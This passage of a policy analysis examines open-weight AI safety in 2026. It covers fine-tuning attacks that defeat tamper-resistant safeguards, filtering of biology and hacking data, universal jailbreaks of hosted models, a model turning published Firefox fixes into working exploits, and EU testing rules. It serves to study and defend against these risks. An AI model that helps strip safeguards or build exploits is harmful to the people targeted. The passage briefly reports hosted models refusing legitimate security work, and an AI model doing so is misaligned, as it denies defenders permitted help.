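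Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and similar methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published in December 2024. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary of the results, TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly, and the protected model wrote less fluently and lost abilities unrelated to the dangerous topics. Che and colleagues separately reached the same conclusion. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison, partly for these reasons and partly because it is expensive and delicate to train.

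Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. The few methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

This gap isn't surprising, because a defender has to choose which attacks to train against, and an attacker can then try something else. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR more widely than most, and added new attacks whenever they found one that broke an early version. That improved the method, but it also means they developed the final version partly against its own test. Qi's team had no such familiarity with the defence, so their tests are the better guide to what a downloader could do.

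### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by trying to keep the model from acquiring it. The largest open experiment was *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used all the data for some models and removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon for others.

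The filter worked in two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and let through those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model, trained to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, then reviewed the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist had flagged, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

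Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a second format in which the model judges each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

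The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still had far less dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning, which can accidentally weaken ordinary refusal training, did not affect them.

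The researchers did not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Someone able to run 100 steps already has nearly everything needed to run more, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Finding good training material may be a stronger obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much expert effort an attacker would need to recover a given amount of skill, so this part of the argument is still a guess.

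The models were also much weaker than the models that worry governments. O'Brien's team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and did not train any of the models to follow instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than 200 times as many parameters. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

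Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of danger. Other teams have removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien's team suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which do not depend on particular facts. If they are right, filtering would do little about loss of control, which depends heavily on how a model tends to behave.

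The team also tested whether teaching the models false biology would add protection. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous documents to include errors and mixed the results into the training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

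### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can still use information that was missing from its training data if that information is in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

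A method called circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous text that a user supplied. It trains a finished model so that its internal processing of harmful topics becomes scrambled. Fine-tuning quickly defeats circuit breaking alone, and filtering alone fails when the user supplies the information. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but none withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

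How much this weakness matters is disputed. O'Brien's team point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, so can its user, and the model then adds little. But a capable model could add more than that by reading hundreds of papers, reconciling them and producing a plan the user could not have written. Human experts search more effectively than novices, though, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test is probably the most useful missing experiment, because most people now use the strongest models as agents with web access.

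### Where the methods stood in 2026

Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems for open-weight safety, grouped by stage in a model's life.

| Stage | What researchers still could not do or did not know |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Whether filtering works for every kind of harm; how to filter in many languages and for larger models; whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless data |
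| Training for tamper resistance | How to make unlearning last; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it retrieves |
| Testing after tampering | Which changes to the weights represent the worst case; which attacks are worth running; how to test thousands of modified models |
| Releasing in stages | How to keep part of a model on the developer's servers without outsiders reconstructing it; whether locking a model to particular hardware is practical |
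| Tracking models after release | How to identify which model someone is using and how people have changed it |

Most research on tamper resistance has looked at fine-tuning, but a downloader can also merge a model with another, delete parts of it or compress it. Casper and colleagues found that no one had yet tested tamper-resistant training properly against these other changes. They also doubted whether anyone could make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse.

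Later evidence from 2026 supports their caution. In May, the paper *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported the finding in its title. In July, Thinking Machines wrote that reducing dangerous skills through data selection or later training was "an active research question rather than an established solution". The company's doubts are somewhat more credible because, as an open-weight developer, it had reasons to present the methods favourably.

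### What OpenAI and others did with filtering

By August 2025, several companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it, or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company removed a few websites or a whole field of knowledge.

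OpenAI is the most informative case because, in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, it also tried to undo its own protections. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found the filtering applied to that model ineffective. *Deep Ignorance*, published the same month, reported a much more encouraging result. The results may differ because of how each team filtered, the size of the models or the strength of the attack. The web browser that gpt-oss used in its biology training would also have helped it fill in missing knowledge.

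Casper and colleagues found the two results hard to reconcile because model cards often omit how much data developers removed and how much computing they spent on filtering. They suggest that the effects of filtering may last if it removes a whole scientific field, but may not if it removes only a narrow topic within one.

The leading Chinese developers had published even less on the subject before October 2026, and Z.ai had instead added hacking practice to GLM-5.3's training.

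### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The company had not set out to build a hacking model, but it had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and security exercises used in reinforcement learning.

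For the open release, Moonshot removed security data at both stages and kept general coding tasks. It then used its own test of exploit development to compare the released model with a similar version trained with the security data included. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, with the software's usual defences switched on. It had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing.

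| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Constantin reported the figures for K3 and DeepSeek's model, which also come from Moonshot's test.

Removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and anyone who downloads it gets a model that is good at writing exploits. Filtering did move it below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. By Moonshot's own measure, the removals therefore kept the release from exceeding the capability already available in open weights, at least compared with that one model.

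Even that modest effect is uncertain. Moonshot has not published the test, and accounts of the launch do not give the number of tasks. But all four scores exactly match the percentages for solving 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21. If the test has 21 tasks, the filtering effect is only two tasks, which could easily be due to luck. A test with a multiple of 21 tasks could give the same percentages and would be somewhat firmer evidence.

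According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over* (2026), Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier writes that Moonshot placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company argued that capability should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

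This is a clear principle, and few developers have stated one. But it sets no fixed limit, so the level that Moonshot considers acceptable in open weights rises as closed models get better at hacking. It also compares open models with closed ones that have system-level safeguards, which a downloaded copy lacks.

The launch post doesn't say whether fine-tuning restores the lost skill, but there are good reasons to think it would. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, filtering began at the start of pretraining. By contrast, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with further training, so K3.1 Pro began with whatever security knowledge K3 already had. Practice material is also easier to find for hacking than for biological weapons, because developers publish details of flaws once they have fixed them and a computer can check whether an exploit works.

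An attacker may not need to recover the lost ability, since the model lost only 9.5 points. The larger problem for Moonshot's approach is that the model could still write exploits well after the removals. Casper and colleagues had asked whether filtering can limit a skill closely tied to a useful one, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Moonshot's result suggests that general coding practice supplies much of what a model needs to write exploits. A developer could probably remove more of the hacking ability only by giving up some of the coding ability its customers want.

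It is unclear how much, if at all, filtering reduced that coding ability, because the reported comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions covers only exploits. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so filtering did not ruin the model.

Moonshot's filtering covered hacking knowledge, but FAR.AI's jailbreak results for K3.1 Pro showed that it did not make the model refuse attackers reliably. Moonshot has reported no comparable filtering for biology or chemistry, where the research evidence for the method is stronger.

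### Was protection available but unused?

Critics sometimes suggest that open-weight developers had working safeguards and chose not to use them. Whether that is fair depends on when each model was released and on the kind of danger.

| Release | What research offered by then | What the developer reported | Is "available but unused" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Nothing shown to survive serious fine-tuning of a large language model | Human uplift trials | No |
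| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | TAR, tested on 8 billion parameters, with a heavy loss of general knowledge and a critical re-evaluation | No tamper-resistant safeguard | No |
| Llama 4 and Qwen3, April 2025 | The same, plus small filtering experiments | Meta mentioned filtering without details; Alibaba reported none in its technical report | No for tamper resistance; partly for disclosure |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | The same; *Deep Ignorance* came out the next month | No tamper-resistant safeguard | No |
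| gpt-oss, August 2025 | *Deep Ignorance*, published the same month | Filtering, which OpenAI's researchers found ineffective | No, because OpenAI tried it |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Biology filtering, tested on 6.9 billion parameters, for under 1% of training compute and no measured loss of unrelated skill | Filtering of personal information only | Partly, for biology |
| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, June and July 2026 | The same | No filtering of dangerous knowledge in the published material | Partly, for biology |
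| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | The same; no demonstrated method for hacking | Removal of hacking data, with a before-and-after score | No for hacking; partly for biology |

Training against simulated attacks was never ready for a leading model, so no developer in the table can be blamed for leaving it out. TAR, one such method, got its strongest results on a model with 8 billion parameters. That model lost much of its general knowledge, and the results did not hold up when other teams attacked it.

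Whether developers should have used biology filtering is less clear. From August 2025, they had a published method, with free code, that cost little to run. The evidence came from small models, and OpenAI's experience was discouraging, but a developer can try a cheap precaution without proof that it will work. The best defence for the 2026 releases is that developers may have begun some of these models before the research came out. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer that discovered the need late would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of its work.

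It is also hard to prove that a company hasn't filtered its training data. DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba may have removed dangerous biology without mentioning it, since companies often leave training data out of their reports. Even then, downloaders couldn't know what the filter removed or whether it worked. Publishing the share of documents removed, along with scores for a filtered and an unfiltered model, would give attackers little help. Moonshot's launch post shows that a company can publish such scores and still sell the model.

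Developers had no effective filter for hacking, and Moonshot's result is a reason to doubt that they will have one soon. They could still make the simpler choice of whether to include hacking practice in training. Moonshot removed it and Z.ai added it within about two months of each other. Judging by Moonshot's figures, leaving it out reduces the danger only modestly, but it requires no new research.

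The criticism is much stronger when it concerns testing. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues released tools for measuring what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a hostile fine-tuning test before release. Thinking Machines ran one for Inkling in July 2026. A developer whose safeguards will probably fail has more reason to measure what its model can do without them, and by 2026 any company able to train a model like V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 could have done so.

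## How much risk does an untested release add?

Most open-weight releases add very little risk, because people can already download something stronger. The exceptions are the few models that surpass all earlier open-weight models at a dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 probably added real hacking risk when Z.ai released it in August 2026. For biological weapons, there is too little published evidence to say whether any release has added much risk.

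Added risk is the harm a release allows beyond what existing models and tools allow. Measuring it means comparing the world with the release to the world without it, and nobody can observe both. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. For example, GLM-5.2 added nothing to hacking compared with what hosted models can do, since GPT-5.5 was already better, but it added a good deal compared with what people could download the day before. Much of the argument about open weights is about which baseline to use.

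### Why a release might add little

Instead of using a newly released model, attackers can try to misuse a stronger hosted model, use an older downloaded model that nobody can withdraw, or work without AI. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses with traditional techniques. He adds that AI has been able to help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) for a few years but has not transformed how attackers work.

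In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI's offensive abilities out of the wrong hands. On that view, restricting hosted models such as Mythos Preview achieves little because open-weight models have closed so much of the gap. But if downloadable models made the restrictions pointless, then publishing those models changed what attackers could do, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that open releases add no risk.

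A second reason for optimism is that defenders can download the models too. Saxe points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before shipping it. He also expects them to adopt AI faster because they are already losing, which gives them more reason to change.

Outsiders can also inspect published weights. UK AISI lists this among the benefits of open release, and its Model Transparency team does research that requires access to weights. Open release also lets outsiders run the tests a developer skipped, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they can't repair the copies already in circulation if the results are bad.

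These arguments are strongest for models that are weaker than one already available to download, and for attackers who need little help. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state hacking unit scores highly on all six and gains little from GLM-5.2. A criminal group with money and time but few specialists could gain much more. Saxe is probably right about skilled teams, but that point doesn't apply to the criminal group.

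### How far behind are open-weight models?

The claim that better closed models already exist is more reassuring the longer those models have existed, because defenders have had more time to prepare. Recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three to ten months.

UK AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well on hacking, then counted the months between their releases. On its short tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was about as old as Opus 4.5 and had not been the best model at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them. Overall, it put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for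 open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

In October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap had widened again, because Barry and UK AISI used different tests. However, UK AISI had warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

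Estimates of the lag in general ability are usually shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached a given model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months since January on the index kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on how long a task a model can complete, with closed models able to handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

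CAISI found a longer gap for V4 Pro. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
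| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading models | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

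### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. Compared with GPT-5.5, V4 Pro scored 90% against 96% on a well-known set of science questions, 44% against 78% on CAISI's private test of moving software between programming languages, and 32% against 71% on hacking exercises.

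*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test and the test questions can leak into training data.

The estimated lag behind closed models also depends on when it is measured. Raschka counts up to the present, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, to 93 days on 3 December. UK AISI compares release dates, so its estimate for a given model stays the same. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

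The most useful estimate for judging added hacking risk is a lag of 4 to 7 months behind closed models, because both underlying estimates measured hacking directly. No comparable estimate exists for biological weapons in this group, and a general score is a poor substitute. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in skill. If closed models improve suddenly, a model four months behind may be far less dangerous than they are, until an open-weight model makes the same jump.

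Price can matter as much as skill. At list prices, an attempt on UK AISI's simulated corporate network costs $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Those 70 attempts might still achieve less than the one, because V4 Pro was much weaker in long attacks. The saving is more worrying on short tasks, where V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

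Users can get some of that saving without open weights. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap hosted model of similar overall ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. Someone who runs a downloaded copy pays for hardware instead of the list price, so their costs could be higher or lower.

### Why matching an older closed model still adds risk

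A downloadable model that only matches a six-month-old closed model can still give an attacker something new, because the attacker can run it without a host's monitoring or account bans.

Saxe accepts most of the facts behind this reply. He writes that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams will monitor and block them. He also thinks attackers can make open-weight models more useful to them than closed ones by removing safety training and adding training in attack skills. He concludes that companies should make strong hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and rapid response. His security argument therefore mostly supports hosted access. He wants more open releases too, but the reason he gives is that abandoning the open-weight market would be risky for American laboratories.

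Hosted models' safeguards can be bypassed too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The right baseline for the added risk is therefore what an attacker can get from a hosted model before the company notices and responds, which is some but not all of what the model can do. Nobody has measured this baseline well. Fasano and colleagues, who had found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass, judged that the model significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors.

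When developers fix a security flaw in an open-source program, the fix often appears in the public code before the update reaches users. In an Epoch AI experiment, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes in the Firefox browser into working attacks during that interval. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

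This result weakens the argument that defenders benefit as much as attackers do. Defenders had already found and fixed these flaws, and the fixes helped the model build the attacks. Stronger closed models could probably do the same, but their hosts have a chance to spot the work and stop it. Researchers ran the experiment, not criminals, so it shows what GLM-5.3 makes possible but not how often anyone does it. Software makers could also reduce the danger by shipping fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

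UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. An untested release makes this time harder to use because defenders don't know it has ended until someone outside the company measures the new model, which took a month for GLM-5.2. Without a test, defenders are less sure how urgently they need to act, though the model itself is no more dangerous.

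Developers may overestimate or underestimate the risk of a release. V4 Pro was less capable than DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied, so a reader who trusted them would have overestimated the danger. A developer that has not run a dangerous-capability test has no good grounds for claiming that its release adds little risk.

### How small steps add up

As OpenAI's researchers warned, a rule that considers only the risk each release adds can approve a series of releases that together add a great deal of risk. Suppose developers may publish a model if it completes a simulated attack no more than 10 percentage points more often than the best model people can already download. Several companies follow the rule, and every two months one of them releases a new model.

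| Release | Success rate | Gain over the best earlier download | Decision | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | | | |
| January | 14% | 9 points | Publish | 9 points |
| March | 22% | 8 points | Publish | 17 points |
| May | 31% | 9 points | Publish | 26 points |
| July | 40% | 9 points | Publish | 35 points |
| September | 48% | 8 points | Publish | 43 points |
| November | 57% | 9 points | Publish | 52 points |

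Each company can truthfully report that its model added little, yet within a year the best downloadable model has gone from rarely succeeding to succeeding more than half the time. The rule would have blocked the November model if the first company had tried to publish it in January. It limits how much each release can add but not the total increase. This is often called a ratchet, after the mechanism that turns only one way, because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases that raised the baseline.

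A fixed limit solves this problem. If the companies had also agreed never to publish a model that succeeds more than 30% of the time, they would have stopped in May. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as such a limit if the company applies them strictly, but Moonshot's aim of staying behind the best closed models could not.

One good objection to the ratchet argument is that defences improve too. If companies patch their systems faster over the year, the model's 57% success rate on an unchanged test overstates the rise in actual harm. This is a reasonable hope for software, which defenders can update in days or weeks. The objection is less convincing for biology, where vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to build.

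The other objection is that a company achieves little by holding back a model if a competitor will soon publish a similar one, because its own release only brings the date forward by a few weeks. That is often true of a single company, but the delays add up when many companies hold back. If the gap before each of the six releases in the example had been two months longer, the 57% model would have arrived after two years instead of one.

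Releases have included both small and large steps in capability. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was eight points ahead of GLM-5.2 in CAISI's figures, while GLM-5.3, announced a month after K3, was 30 points ahead in Z.ai's. A rule based on added risk would probably have flagged GLM-5.3 if Z.ai had adopted one and run the test before deciding whether to release it.

### Evidence from novices in a laboratory

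The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with practical biology, the randomised trial of 153 novices, found no significant effect on the core laboratory tasks. This is fairly strong evidence that open releases in 2025 gave beginners little practical help. The participants used the best models of the time, which were generally ahead of anything they could have downloaded, and the models' safety classifiers, one of the main protections that hosts provide, were off. Critics of open weights should take this evidence seriously because the trial measured what people could do in the laboratory, not how well a model answers questions.

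But the result has aged quickly. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by well under a year, so the best ones available in late 2026 are stronger in general ability than the models in the trial. A study of 153 people split into two groups can also miss a modest benefit, which would matter for a harm as severe as a pandemic. And because the trial tested beginners, it is weak evidence of what a model could do for someone with laboratory training.

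Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The trial makes such help seem less likely for those models. But a company that publishes the weights of a similarly capable model a year later can't rely on the same safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

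Even extensive testing may not show how much risk a model adds. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Evidence of misuse

Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. These companies can see how people use models on the companies' own servers, but nobody has a similar view of how people use downloaded models. Publicly known cases will therefore tend to involve hosted models, so a shortage of confirmed cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

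*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical security flaws in October 2026, including one in GitLab, a platform that companies use to store and manage code. People called it "Black October" and saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert's best guess was that behind-the-scenes work to patch the internet had accelerated. He was also cautious about drawing conclusions from a suspected theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has a long history of hacks.

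These events are better evidence about AI in general than about open-weight models. Disclosing a flaw doesn't reveal which model found it, or whether AI was involved, and defenders disclose flaws to fix them. Attributing a share of the harm to downloadable models would require evidence from individual attacks, such as a copy of the model on an attacker's machine.

### Evidence of defensive use

The most specific example of an open-weight model helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He said attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. He thinks the industry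 should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

The Hugging Face case shows that a downloadable model can help a defender during a real incident. A defender may prefer one because hosted models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, as Claude Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's tests suggest. But Hugging Face employs AI specialists and hosts open-weight models as its business, so its experience is weak evidence of what a hospital with a small IT department could do. It is also unclear from this case whether a hosted model with fewer restrictions would have worked just as well.

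Anthropic tried that approach with Mythos Preview. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This gave defenders a head start without handing the model to attackers, but only organisations that Anthropic chose could take part. Anyone can download open weights, including small security teams that no company would think to invite, but attackers get them on the same day.

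## Do any laws or commitments require testing before weights are published?

No law or commitment requires every developer of a powerful open-weight model to publish dangerous-capability tests before releasing it. The European Union requires testing of the models it considers riskiest, including open-weight ones, but developers can keep the results private. California makes large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments, but only for models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and several leading open-weight models used far less. The US government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, and China's binding rules concentrate on AI services offered to the public.

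| Rules | Whom they cover | What they require by the time of release | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk" on the EU market | Testing and risk reduction, with no duty to publish results | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with fuller duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A public report, including a summary of risk assessments from the larger developers | Covered |
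| US federal review | Companies that take part | Government review, with few public details | Apparently left out |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Risk assessment and a published safety framework | Covered on the same terms as others |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | A security assessment and filing for services that could sway public opinion | Probably outside the rules unless someone offers the model as a service |

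### The European Union's duty to test

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's official text, the law presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computing power, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters and the size of the training data. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

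*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model cause harm. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The article doesn't list particular dangers, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models as examples of systemic risk. A developer could therefore hardly meet the duty by testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests.

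The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so their developers must still test them. Under *Article 53*, the exemption applies to developers that release a model under a licence letting people use, modify and distribute it, and that publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. These developers need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If V4 Pro counts as a model with systemic risk, DeepSeek would therefore have to test it despite the MIT License.

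The EU AI Act does not require developers to publish their tests or results. They must document them, but they give the documentation to regulators on request, and regulators must keep it confidential. A developer could therefore comply in full and still release a model with no published test, so an empty safety section in a model card is not evidence that the developer broke EU law.

The duties apply once a developer puts a model on the EU market, including by offering it for download. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that a developer should notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within two weeks after a model meets the computing threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to the recital, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance is harder to secure afterwards. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have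 until August 2027 to comply. That grace period covers DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, whether or not they count as models with systemic risk.

### Who signed the code of practice

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

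In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Nvidia were not listed, so most of the developers that released open-weight models without published tests had not signed the code.

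Companies that stay out must still obey the Act and show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Outsiders therefore have no agreed standard for judging, for example, what Z.ai should have tested before releasing GLM-5.2. Companies that signed are not exempt from the Act either, as Kroet (2025) reported when the first 26 joined.

### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes four main powers:

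- The Commission can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model itself, or have others do so, and demand access for the purpose.
- It can order a developer to reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access. This could be important for untested releases, because a developer that had run no tests would have to admit it, claim tests it hadn't run, or risk a fine for not answering.

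In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, with one set of questions on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The recipients came from different regions, but the Commission did not publish the full list, according to Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). Cornelißen reports that most requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Some Chinese open-weight developers may therefore have received one, but this is a guess.

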